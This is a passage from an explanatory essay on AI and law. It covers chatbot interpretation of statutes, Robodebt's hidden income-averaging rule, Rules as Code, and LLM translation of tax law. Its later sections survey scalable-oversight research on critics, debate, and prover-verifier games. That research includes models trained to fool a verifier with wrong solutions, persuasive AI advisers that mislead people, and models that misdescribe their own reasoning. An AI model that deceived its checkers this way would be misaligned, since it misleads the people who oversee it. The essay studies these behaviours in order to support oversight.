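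Lawyers in those cases caught the errors because anyone can look up a quotation and find that it doesn't exist. Courts also receive many filings with invented citations and have begun to punish the lawyers responsible, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*. A chatbot's reading of "landscaping" can't be checked by looking it up, and nobody could have tested Newsom's questions if he hadn't disclosed them.

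The federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 allows judges and staff to use AI but warns against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. The European Union's AI Act also says that the final decision must remain human, Corbo explains, and it classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help judges research and interpret the law or apply it to facts. The same classification covers systems used in arbitration and other private dispute resolution when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. It excludes systems used for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments.

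These rules determine who signs the decision, but a judge who makes the final decision can still take the meaning of its key word from a chatbot. Scher suggests that US ethics rules may already cover this. They restrict ex parte communications, in which a judge hears about a case from someone while the parties are absent and can't reply. It isn't clear that a chatbot counts as "someone", but the carpenter's lawyer can't answer an argument she never heard, whether it came from a person or a chatbot.

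Arbitration has moved faster, partly because parties can agree to almost any procedure. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing each award. A start-up, Fortuna Arbitration, offers Arbitrus.ai, which takes evidence and arguments from both sides and issues rulings. Its developers tested it on 100 invented disputes, with briefs written by another language model, and had people check, among other things, whether the cited authorities existed. Such a test can catch fabricated cases, but it can't show how the system would handle a disputed word like "landscaping" after real lawyers on both sides had carefully prepared their arguments about its meaning.

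### Human judges as the comparison

Supporters can fairly reply that human judges are inconsistent and opaque too. Sympathy swayed the judges in the war crimes experiment, although it had no bearing on the legal question. A judge can choose a dictionary to suit a conclusion, and nobody can inspect the judge's mind to check. Juries give no reasons. No court has ever met the standard of always reading a word the same way and always stating the true cause of its decisions.

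The critics' studies don't answer this reply, because most of them lack the relevant comparison. GPT-4 had an error rate of one in six, but Purushothama and colleagues don't report how often a judge would correctly guess the majority's view of the same 138 disputes. Given the false consensus bias, judges might do worse. Researchers could easily find out by asking 50 judges to predict the public's answers, with the nine wordings divided among them. Until someone does, nobody can say whether a judge with a chatbot is a better guide to ordinary meaning than a judge alone.

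Human inconsistency differs from AI inconsistency in ways that matter to the people affected. The carpenter's lawyer can see which way a judge is leaning at a hearing and argue back. A judge with a stake in the case has to step aside, and a judge who ruled last year that trampolines count as landscaping will have to explain a change of mind. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that a ruling's legitimacy comes from such procedures. They suggest that a judge who let an octopus pick the winner would not have decided the case properly, however good the opinion was. Juries keep their authority without giving reasons because people trust how they deliberate.

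The reply is therefore strongest where the law is clear and the main risk is that a judge won't follow it. GPT did well on that kind of case in both of Posner and Saran's experiments, and a judge could use GPT to catch a missed precedent. The reply is weakest for a borderline word such as "landscaping", where a trivial change can flip the model's answer.

Waldon and colleagues propose that judges ask chatbots for arguments they may have overlooked about a word's meaning, instead of asking what the word means. In the carpenter's case, a chatbot might point out that the statute's other sections all concern plants and soil, or that landscapers often install patios and walls. The judge would check each point, give both sides a chance to respond, and say in the opinion which one was persuasive. This use depends less on the chatbot giving the same answer each time. If it produced different arguments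 the next day, the carpenter could still read the reason she lost and challenge it on appeal.

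## When the rule that decides cases is software

A judge who asks a chatbot about "landscaping" still has to publish an opinion, and the losing side can appeal. But most legal decisions never reach a judge. Tax offices and benefit agencies make them in bulk, often with software, and the person affected may see only a letter stating an amount.

### From statute to penalty notice

Suppose a statute penalises late tax returns but spares anyone with a "reasonable excuse", and the tax office wants software to apply it.

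| Step | What the office does | What it decides without the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | Collects the provisions on late returns | Whether an old transitional provision still applies |
| Choosing an interpretation | Takes "reasonable excuse" to mean seven days in hospital | Six days, or a flood, is no excuse |
| Coding | Writes the test as a program | A return counts as filed when it clears the processing queue, not when the taxpayer sends it |
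| Feeding in data | Imports hospital records | A missing record means no hospital stay |
| Issuing the decision | Sends a penalty notice automatically | No officer looks at the case unless the taxpayer complains |

The legislature voted on the words "reasonable excuse" but never on the figure of seven days, which the staff who chose it may have considered a technical detail. Guitton, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible automatically processable regulation*, warn that people who turn vague terms into code tend to interpret them ad hoc. The paper's example is traffic rules that let drivers overtake if there is "a suitable gap" ahead. A driver judges the gap by eye, but a program needs a distance for every speed and kind of weather, and someone has to choose those numbers.

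Even collecting the right provisions can be difficult. Korea gives tax and procurement benefits to small and medium enterprises, and it changed the size limits in 2015. A transitional provision let firms that had qualified under the old limits keep their status until 31 March 2018. That provision is in the addenda after the main text of the law, where the official edition keeps old addenda long after they expire. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) wrote the rule as code and compared its results with the status that listed companies had disclosed in their annual reports, across 10,901 cases. The code matched 83–86% of the disclosures when it left out the transitional provision and 89–90% when it included it.

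People can also code the same text differently. Bae recounts a study in which legally trained coders encoded Australia's Copyright Act differently unless they first agreed on key terms. In another, applying competing readings of Italy's electoral law to the same 2022 votes changed which deputies were elected.

### How Robodebt created debts

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people based on a calculation that the law didn't allow. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview of its report.

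The Department of Human Services had long compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. Before claiming a debt, they contacted recipients and, if necessary, their employers. Under Robodebt, the department planned to review 866,857 cases from three past years, mostly online and with as little staff time as possible.

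The software asked recipients to explain any difference between the two figures. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or confirmed that the employer's total was correct, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights of the employment period and treated the result as their income in each one. Nobody warned recipients that confirming a correct total could create a debt.

Suppose a carpenter works for a builder from July to December and earns $2,000 a fortnight. From January to June she has no income and claims a hypothetical benefit of $600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $200 in a fortnight. The builder reports $26,000 for the financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June, and the software averages this to $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights.

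| Each fortnight from January to June | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $200 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $400 |

The carpenter owes nothing, but over 13 fortnights the false overpayment comes to $5,200, and the 10% penalty the department added to debts brings the supposed debt to $5,720.

If the builder had reported the exact dates of her job, the software would have put all her income in the first half of the year and calculated no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year, so whether she got a bill for $5,720 could depend on how the builder had filled in a form. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but people with steady full-time jobs seldom need benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy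 that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

### A readable law and a hidden rule

The Social Security Act was clear that the relevant period for these payments was the fortnight, and a court document published by Victoria Legal Aid cites the section that says so. The carpenter could have read the Act, or had someone explain it to her, and correctly declared no income from January to June.

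The rule that decided cases was the average, and it appeared nowhere in the Act. The debt notices didn't explain it either, and the Commission found that nobody could understand how the department had calculated the debts. Yet the calculation was a simple division, and nobody could have detected it by measuring the Act's complexity.

Ministers didn't see the rule clearly either. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month left out averaging and stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues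 who were preparing that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It found that four other people referred to the Commission, including the minister at the time, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

The department also had early evidence that the debts would be wrong. Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots contacted the department, so about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department went ahead, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The reviews went back as far as five years, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months.

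Several institutions could have stopped the scheme. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the software's rules accurately reflected the law. Tribunal members did better and set aside some debts because an average couldn't prove what anyone had earned. But the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so the department could correct one person's debt and keep averaging everyone else's income.

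Deanna Amato challenged her debt of about $2,900 in the Federal Court. The debt fell to $1.48 when the government recalculated it, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. In November 2019 the court declared that the original demand had no proper basis. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts.

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. Robodebt got people's income wrong, but a fraud finding depends on what a person knew and intended, which income data can't establish. MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire and could treat a failure to reply as an admission. The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made without human involvement and reversed 93% of them.

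### Rules as Code

Robodebt's software contained a legal rule that outsiders couldn't inspect. Rules as Code is the practice of publishing legal rules in a form computers can execute, alongside or in place of ordinary text. The OECD promoted the idea in *Cracking the Code*, a 2020 working paper by James Mohun and Alex Roberts. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, a study for the research project COHUBICOL, quotes their view that Rules as Code "envisions a fundamental transformation of the rulemaking process itself". Some supporters want drafters to write text and code at the same time, so that finding problems in one helps them improve the other. Others have more modest aims. Waddington, for example, wants code that people can trace back to the legislation and that adds no assumptions to it.

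Since 2018, Denmark has required new legislation to be ready for digital use, and France's public finance administration has coded parts of the country's tax law. In 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales translated a regulation on community gaming into code, and its consumer agency used the code to build a compliance tool. But *Law at the Speed of AI* describes most such work as still at the pilot stage and largely confined to prescriptive rules, such as those for benefits and tax.

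The French administration used Catala, a programming language for law that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced in 2021. Its users put the code for each provision beside the provision's text. Catala also follows the usual structure of a statute, with a general rule first and exceptions after it. In a simplified notation, a short penalty provision might look like this:

```
1. A person who files a return late must pay a penalty of $100.
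      penalty = 100  if late

2. The penalty is $200 if the person also filed late last year.
      exception to 1:
      penalty = 200  if late and late_last_year

3. A person with a reasonable excuse does not have to pay.
      exception to 1:
      penalty = 0    if late and days_in_hospital >= 7
```

Suppose the carpenter files late for the second year in a row and has been in hospital for the past two weeks. Provision 2 sets her penalty at $200, and provision 3 sets it at zero. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), Catala reports a conflict in such a case and returns an empty result when no rule supplies an answer. Someone who files on time would get an empty result, because none of the three provisions sets a penalty for them.

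Any human reader would resolve both problems without noticing them, since obviously the excuse takes priority and people who file on time pay nothing. The warnings are pedantic for a three-line rule, but the same check could find two contradictory exceptions in a bill with forty, while the legislature still has time to fix them.

But Catala would give no warning about the seven days. The program would run without an error and give a $100 penalty to a carpenter who lost her records in a flood.

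Sources disagree about which software error researchers found using Catala in French family benefits. *Closing the Loop* reports an error in the benefits agency's official software. Bae reports that Catala's results matched those of the official simulator, and that the error was a rule missing from OpenFisca, a separate program. In both accounts, researchers found a mistake by coding the same law again and comparing the results.

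### Whether code makes law more legible

Published code would have made Robodebt's error easy to demonstrate. A welfare charity could have entered the details of someone who earned income for only six months of the year and seen the code calculate a false debt. But this assumes that the agency runs the same code it publishes. Officials who left income averaging out of a Cabinet proposal could also have left it out of the published code.

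Few people can read a program, so most would benefit only through tools built on it. The carpenter could use an official calculator to find out her penalty, then change six days in hospital to seven and see the penalty disappear. She could not have learned that from the words "reasonable excuse". She can predict the office's decision better than before, but only because the office has replaced a flexible standard with a rigid one that may be wrong.

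Diver's main concern is this loss of flexibility. He distinguishes legalism, in which people simply obey commands, from legality, in which they can also interpret and contest the rules that bind them. Someone has to judge how a written rule applies before it affects anybody, and a lawyer can argue that six days should count. Software can impose the penalty before anyone has considered the question. Diver thinks some versions of Rules as Code could strengthen legal protection. He places them on a spectrum, from labels that make statutes easier to search to code that a legislature enacts as law and a computer enforces automatically. He sees more potential for fundamental change as versions get closer to automatically enforced law. He also warns that people may treat a benefits calculator's answer as legally correct even when it isn't.

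Guitton and colleagues suggest a way to preserve alternative readings. Several people with different backgrounds independently mark the vague terms and write down how they understand each one. They then try to agree on a common reading. If they can't, the program includes all the readings and tells users that another interpretation is possible. For the carpenter, a one-sentence notice beside the $100 penalty could say that other excuses may count and that she can ask an officer to decide. This would require some officers' time, an expense Robodebt's designers were trying to avoid.

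Some standards should probably stay out of code. German hospitals may have to perform a minimum number of certain treatments each year, but a hospital below the threshold can keep its entitlement unless insurers have justified, substantial doubts about its forecast. Bae, who treats this standard as one that programmers cannot encode, found that the share of hospital sites below the threshold that kept their entitlement rose from 34% to 64% over four years of decisions. A formula fixed in the first year would not have predicted that rise.

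### Language models as translators

Coding law by hand is slow and expensive. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) report that Direct File, the US tax agency's free filing system, took more than two years and at least $16 million to build. They asked language models to turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs, then checked the programs against returns prepared by accountants. Their test covered 26 forms, and the full program had more than 10,000 lines.

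| Model | Cells correct, first attempt | Returns correct, first attempt | Returns correct after the model revised its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 99.3% | 95% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.8% | 62.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.9% | 55% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.3% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.4% | 27.5% | 75% |

Claude Fable 5.1 got 94% of the cells right but little more than half the returns, because one wrong cell can make a whole return wrong. In the revision stage, the models ran their programs on a separate set of returns with known answers and corrected the code where the results differed. Writing a program also worked better than calculating the tax directly. Without a program, GPT-6 got only 66% of returns right, even with web access.

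These results are impressive, but the tax agency had already done much of the interpretation when it wrote the forms. A new statute has no forms and no returns with known answers to use in correcting the code. Someone has to work out those answers by hand, and that person's reading of the law becomes the standard for the program.

An excerpt that Han and colleagues print from a generated program shows how an interpretive shortcut can get into the code. US taxpayers can deduct up to $40,000 of state and local taxes, and the cap falls by 30 cents for each dollar of "modified adjusted gross income" above $500,000, to a minimum of $10,000. The program uses ordinary adjusted gross income, with a comment noting that the two are roughly the same. They are the same for most people, but the modified figure adds back some income earned abroad. Someone with an ordinary figure of $500,000 and another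 $100,000 of untaxed foreign earnings should have a cap of

$40,000 − (0.30 × $100,000) = $10,000

The program as printed gives $40,000. It could still get a perfect score on any set of test returns that didn't include such a person.

Tests on statutes themselves are older or less demanding. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), GPT-4o translated 13 US state laws on data breaches into Python. Nearly all of the code compiled, and it captured most features of the laws accurately. *Closing the Loop* cites a test in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was valid, meaning that it followed Catala's grammar, whether or not it followed the law. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), models had three chances to repair faulty code for legal reasoning problems, and some did much better than others.

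The typical errors matter more than the scores, because better models will raise the scores. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports four attempts with a model from January 2024. The model called functions that didn't exist, which was easy to catch because the program stopped. It also ignored time limits unless the prompt required them. In three of the four attempts, the code ran and looked plausible but was wrong, and nobody noticed until work on the paper much later.

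Bae's research suggests that many tests also overstate how well the models perform. Researchers usually grade a program against answers written by someone who has read the same law, so a program can score well by making the same mistakes as that person. Bae had four models write the Korean rule from different selections of the law, then graded the results against both Bae's own reading of the law and the companies' disclosures. For three of the models, Bae's method of selecting provisions had a smaller advantage when the results were graded against the disclosures. A company can misjudge its own status, but its disclosures are independent of the person who wrote the test.

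### When text and code disagree

Suppose the carpenter files late after six days in hospital. A court might well find her excuse reasonable, but the software fines her $100. The legislature could have enacted the text as law and treated the code as an aid, enacted the code and treated the text as an explanation, or given both equal force.

When the text of a law conflicts with the code that applies it, the text should prevail. Code treats identical cases identically, and it is what most people will encounter, but if it prevailed, a programming error would be binding law until the legislature amended it. Most legislators also couldn't read what they were voting on, and judges would have little room to deal with a flood or a pandemic that the programmer hadn't considered. Giving text and code equal force wouldn't resolve the conflict, because a court would still have to choose between them.

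There should be one exception. If the official calculator shows that the carpenter owes nothing, and she relies on it, the tax office shouldn't be able to penalise her later for the calculator's error. Fuller's point about justified expectations applies here. Agencies would lose some revenue, but they would have a good reason to test their code.

Giving the legal text priority over the software isn't enough. In Australia the Social Security Act always prevailed over the department's software, but Robodebt still ran for four years because each recipient had to discover the conflict and prove it alone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended in its *Report* (2023) that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and that the tribunal's successor publish its significant first-level decisions on social security. In September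 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would create a public register of automated systems and let the Ombudsman audit them, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

The register and publication alone would not have helped people whose debts matched one the tribunal had already rejected. When one person proves that the software departs from the statute, the agency should have to correct the code and recalculate every other case decided the same way. Human officers would need years to reopen hundreds of thousands of files, but an agency that has kept its data can rerun them all with the corrected program.

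## Using AI to help people check law

People had to find the error in Robodebt themselves, after the government had demanded money from them. A legislature can catch mistakes while it can still amend the text, but a language model can draft more in an afternoon than anyone will read before the vote. Reviewing a long AI-drafted bill is a scalable oversight problem, because legislators can't fully check the text unaided.

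### Why reading a sample isn't enough

Suppose a legislator and an aide have two days to review an AI-drafted tax bill with 1,000 provisions, ten of them defective. They read 50 at random. Each defect has a 95% chance of escaping, so the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to read about 260 provisions, and they would still probably miss most of the defects.

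The 40% figure also assumes that the aide recognises every defect on sight. If the aide recognises only half of them, the chance falls to 22%. Some defects involve two provisions that look fine separately, such as a definition of "State" that leaves out Washington DC and a grant to "each State" 600 sections later. A random sample of 50 has about one chance in 400 of including both.

Checking a random sample of a bill's provisions can easily miss a serious problem. A bill of 1,000 provisions may have 999 sound ones and one that a lobbyist wrote to save a client millions, and a sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including that one. Factories can rely on samples because a crate of bolts is still worth having if a few are bad.

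Three of the ten defects show what other methods can and can't catch:

- The bill means to spare people who are in hospital on the filing date from the late-filing penalty in section 12, but it cites section 21, which charges interest.
- Current law gives people who start trading partway through the year three extra months to file. The bill replaces that law and leaves the rule out.
- One provision waives penalties for firms that meet four conditions, and only one company in the country meets them all.

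### Summaries of bills

The usual shortcut to reading a law is to read a summary. The Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan research for Congress, tried using AI to clear a backlog of bill summaries. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that less than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Legis1 puts the number of summaries at 3,000, so fewer than 90 passed. In 2024 the service had reviewed some of the AI summaries Politico offered its subscribers, and a service official told FedScoop that they "did not pass the test".

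A pass rate doesn't show how serious the failures were. One summary might fail because it describes a provision that doesn't exist, and another because it breaks a rule of house style. The result also depends on which model is used. The service told the committee that $1.6 million would help it hire AI-focused staff and obtain a confidential, specialised model.

AI graders have given higher marks on a related task. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared six models' reasoning about 15 Romanian legislative changes with the official statements of reasons. AI judges gave three of the models an average of about 4.6 out of 5 for closeness to the official version, and the others between 3.75 and 4. Lenient grading may be one reason these marks are higher than those in Washington, but the tasks and models also differed. The benchmark in *Thomson* (2026) also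 uses an AI grader to score summaries of 3,269 US bills for accuracy, completeness and other qualities.

Research on medical records suggests that such graders may overlook omissions. Lin and Welch (2026), in *OmitEHR*, report that omissions are the most common failure evaluations find in AI summaries of patients' records. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges check what a clinical note contains but miss what it leaves out. One judge already in use had explicit instructions not to count omissions as errors.

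An accurate summary of the tax bill could hide all three defects. It might say that the bill protects people in hospital, which is what the drafter evidently meant, and that it gives relief to "certain firms". It would leave out the three extra months because the bill doesn't mention them. The summary would have to compare the bill with current law to reveal that loss.

Lin and Welch's method for catching omissions in AI summaries could also work for summaries of bills. They trained a tool on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common, to predict which sentences a clinician would include and flag those missing from an AI summary. The Congressional Research Service could train a similar tool on its decades of bill summaries written by people.

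### Simplified law

A model can also rewrite each provision in easier words. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila et al., 2025) tested this kind of rewriting on 4,563 people. Participants read short texts from fields they had not studied, in the original, in a version simplified by Google's Gemini, or in both, and answered multiple-choice questions with five options. The instructions given to Gemini had been automatically revised over 824 rounds. Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2% overall, and by 3.5 percentage points for legal texts. Readers also became more confident, including about law.

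The gain is real but small, and readers of the simplified texts still got more than half the questions wrong. Greater confidence is reasonable if readers understand more, but it would be dangerous if it came from smooth prose, because an inaccurate rewrite could also make readers more confident.

Guidroz and colleagues used another Gemini model to check each rewrite. It split the original into separate claims, looked for each one in the new version and added up penalty points. A rewrite got two points for losing a whole claim and four for adding a false one. Those weights may suit an encyclopedia article, but a claim lost from a statute could be an exception to a rule, such as "unless section 12 applies".

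*Towards Clear, Simple, and Inclusive Legal Language* (Zimina-Poirot, Gledhill and Bouyé, 2025) shows the limits of simplification with a clause from Britain's Equality Act 2010. The clause allows people to be treated differently because of age if this is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". ChatGPT's version requires a good reason and actions that are "fair and reasonable". The advice charity Citizens Advice had written that there must be a good enough reason, and gave the example that a doctor's surgery may offer free flu jabs only to people over 65 because they are more likely to become seriously ill.

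ChatGPT's wording changes the test. British courts ask, among other things, whether a less discriminatory measure would have achieved the same aim. A building firm that bars everyone over 60 from ladders might think its rule fair and reasonable, but a fitness test could protect workers without excluding everyone in that age group. A 61-year-old carpenter who read ChatGPT's version might give up a good claim.

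The human version leaves out the same test, as well as the point that the firm has to prove its case, which ChatGPT kept. Its advantage is the flu example, which helps readers see what kind of reason counts. Zimina-Poirot and colleagues conclude that automatic tools produce fluent rewrites but don't take account of legal implications or of what readers need the text for. They give examples but don't measure how often this happens. A current model would probably supply an example like the flu one if asked, but it would still have to find out whether the reader wants to sue, comply or vote.

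Simplification could help people notice the hospital defect. A faithful rewrite would read, "If you were in hospital on the filing date, you do not pay interest." An aide who expected the word "penalty" would immediately notice that it says "interest" instead. Simplifying the company's waiver would make it easier to read, but it wouldn't look any more suspicious.

### Asking another model for faults

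An aide could instead give the bill to a second model and ask what is wrong with it. Suppose the model flags six of the ten defects and 20 sound provisions. At ten minutes each, checking all 26 would take the aide four hours and 20 minutes. Reading 50 provisions chosen at random would take almost twice as long and turn up half a defect on average.

Whether a critic helps depends on how good it is and what the aide does with its report. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested both points on programming and logic problems. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the judge stopped endorsing wrong solutions. In the other two,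 the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as evidence in themselves instead of checking them.

A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, which helps an aide who has only two days. The judges were AI models and the problems had definite answers, so the numbers may not apply to legislation, but the advice about checking probably does. If the critic reports that the hospital provision cites the wrong section, the aide can check this in a minute by reading sections 12 and 21. The critic would need the current law as well as the bill to spot the missing three months.

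### Debate before a human judge

Some objections can't be settled by looking up a section of the law, such as a claim by the company's lobbyist that dozens of firms qualify for the waiver. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with questions about science-fiction stories. Two models that could read the story argued for different answers. The judge couldn't read it, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

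*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test with 507 people and no hidden text. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

| Judges | Without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
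|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues, people given an adviser | 51% | 49% | |
| Carro and colleagues, people given a debate | 41% | | 58% |

Debate beat the single adviser in both studies, but the 58% accuracy in one of them is not much better than chance. Khan and colleagues' judges did far better, probably in large part because they had verified quotations. Khan and colleagues limit their result to debates with verifiable evidence, since a debater could otherwise invent a different story. Bills suit this requirement well because software can instantly confirm whether a quoted provision exists.

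When Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate after debates and less accurate after hearing a single adviser. A legislator who hears only from the lobbyist's model should therefore expect to judge less accurately as such models become more persuasive.

Debate is a poor substitute for reading the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine kinds of task, and they always did better with a debate than with a single adviser. But debates didn't beat giving the judge the article in question, and they helped little or not at all when no information was hidden. The aide should read the waiver's four conditions before listening to anyone argue about them.

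Later work has tried having models cooperate instead of debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step. The weakest AI judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

Carro and colleagues also found that combining judges' individual verdicts in a vote, with more weight for confident judges, gave 65% accuracy. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy (63% before and 62% after). A committee using a debate could therefore have its members write down their own verdicts before they confer.

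A debate also needs a question, so the legislator can stage a debate about the waiver only after a critic or a search has found the waiver.

### Breaking the bill into parts

A claim about a whole bill, such as "nobody will pay a penalty they don't pay now", is too large to check at once. The aide can ask a model for a table of every penalty in the bill, showing who pays it, who is exempt and the section number, and then check each row against the text. The hospital exemption would be missing from the row for section 12 and would appear under interest. Tools such as STARA, which attach the relevant definitions to each passage, would make the rows more reliable.

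In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when such checks justify accepting a claim. Their model comes from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI system answers. For example, if a conference schedule must meet J requirements and breaks one of them, checking a requirement at random has at least a 1/J chance of exposing the conflict.

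Each additional check gives people another chance to make a mistake. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, a claim is rejected if it fails one check. If a tired aide wrongly marks one check in 100 as failed, a true claim has only a 37% chance of passing 100 checks (0.99¹⁰⁰). Splitting the work into smaller checks helps only if each is easy enough to lower the total risk of error.

Splitting up work can also hide the connections between the parts. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their combined verdict was unreliable. Splitting up a bill poses the same risk, since the definition of "State" and the grant that relies on it may go to different people.

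### Training models to write checkable work

A developer could also train the drafting model to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose but its solutions became long and largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

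Kirchner and colleagues then trained a much smaller model to tell right solutions from wrong ones. In each round, they randomly assigned the large model a helpful or a sneaky role. They rewarded it for convincing the small model, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. Repeating this made the small model harder to fool. It also made the solutions the large model wrote in its helpful role easier for people to judge, although nobody had trained it on people's judgements.

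Kirchner and colleagues' final model was as easy to check as the one they started with and solved more problems, but it solved fewer than the model trained only to be correct. They call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suspect it could be smaller if one model found the answer and another wrote it up for people to check.

Legislatures might gladly accept a model that drafts slightly less capably but much more clearly. But the training depended on knowing the right answer to every problem, and a tax bill has no known right answer. Separating the solution from the write-up is also less useful in law than in mathematics, where a clear proof can replace an obscure one because both establish the same theorem. Courts will go on applying an obscure statute even if someone writes a clear explanation of it.

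### Running people through the bill

Legislators often know what should happen to a particular person even when they can't follow the text of a bill. Before the aide looks at the draft, the legislator's office could write down some cases and the result it wants in each. A model would then apply the bill to those cases, or a program would if the rules are precise enough.

| Person or firm | Result the office wants | Result under the bill |
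|---|---|---|
| A carpenter in hospital on the filing date, who files a week late | No penalty | Penalty, but no interest |
| A carpenter who started trading in July and files two months after the usual deadline | No penalty | Penalty |
| Every registered firm, if it filed a month late | All pay | All pay except one |

These cases expose all three defects, including the missing rule that a summary would have left out, and nobody has to follow an explanation of the text to see them. Software could also generate thousands of cases and show the office only pairs of similar people who get very different results.

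Someone still has to think of the right cases, and the results depend on how well the model applies the bill. If two models from different developers disagree about a case, one may have misread the bill, or the bill may be unclear, and the drafter should review the case either way. The tax office's software may later treat the carpenter differently from both models. Han and colleagues' work on tax forms gives the method some support, because models in that work improved their programs by checking them against returns with known answers. Writing such answers for a new bill takes effort, but it is policy work that legislators are supposed to do.

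### When people understand only the explanation

A legislator who reads only a summary, critique or debate about a bill is voting on a text they know only through someone else's explanation. If that explanation is wrong, the legislator will misunderstand the bill, even if they feel they understand it clearly.

People are poor at noticing by themselves when an AI adviser is consistently wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer questions on science, probability and logic, then discuss five of them with an AI adviser that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the accurate adviser more than the inaccurate one, and it persuaded them more often (67% of the time, against 21%).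 Without that feedback, the inaccurate adviser persuaded people 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%.

Legislators rarely get timely feedback. The hospital mistake would come to light when a patient received a penalty notice, perhaps two years after the vote.

An explanation can also misrepresent how a model reached its answer, and Zhang and colleagues cite several studies showing that models don't reliably describe their own reasoning. But someone checking a bill mainly needs to know whether the explanation matches the text, and people can test that without seeing inside the model because the text is public and fixed. Three kinds of safeguard rely on this test.

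An office can use independent models, so that one may catch defects another misses. If two models each miss one defect in ten and their misses are unrelated, only one defect in 100 will get past both. If they learned from similar text and the second misses 60% of the defects the first missed, six in 100 will get past both. Carro and colleagues found some evidence that using different models helps. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different AI models from 58% to 64%, while single-model panels got slightly worse.

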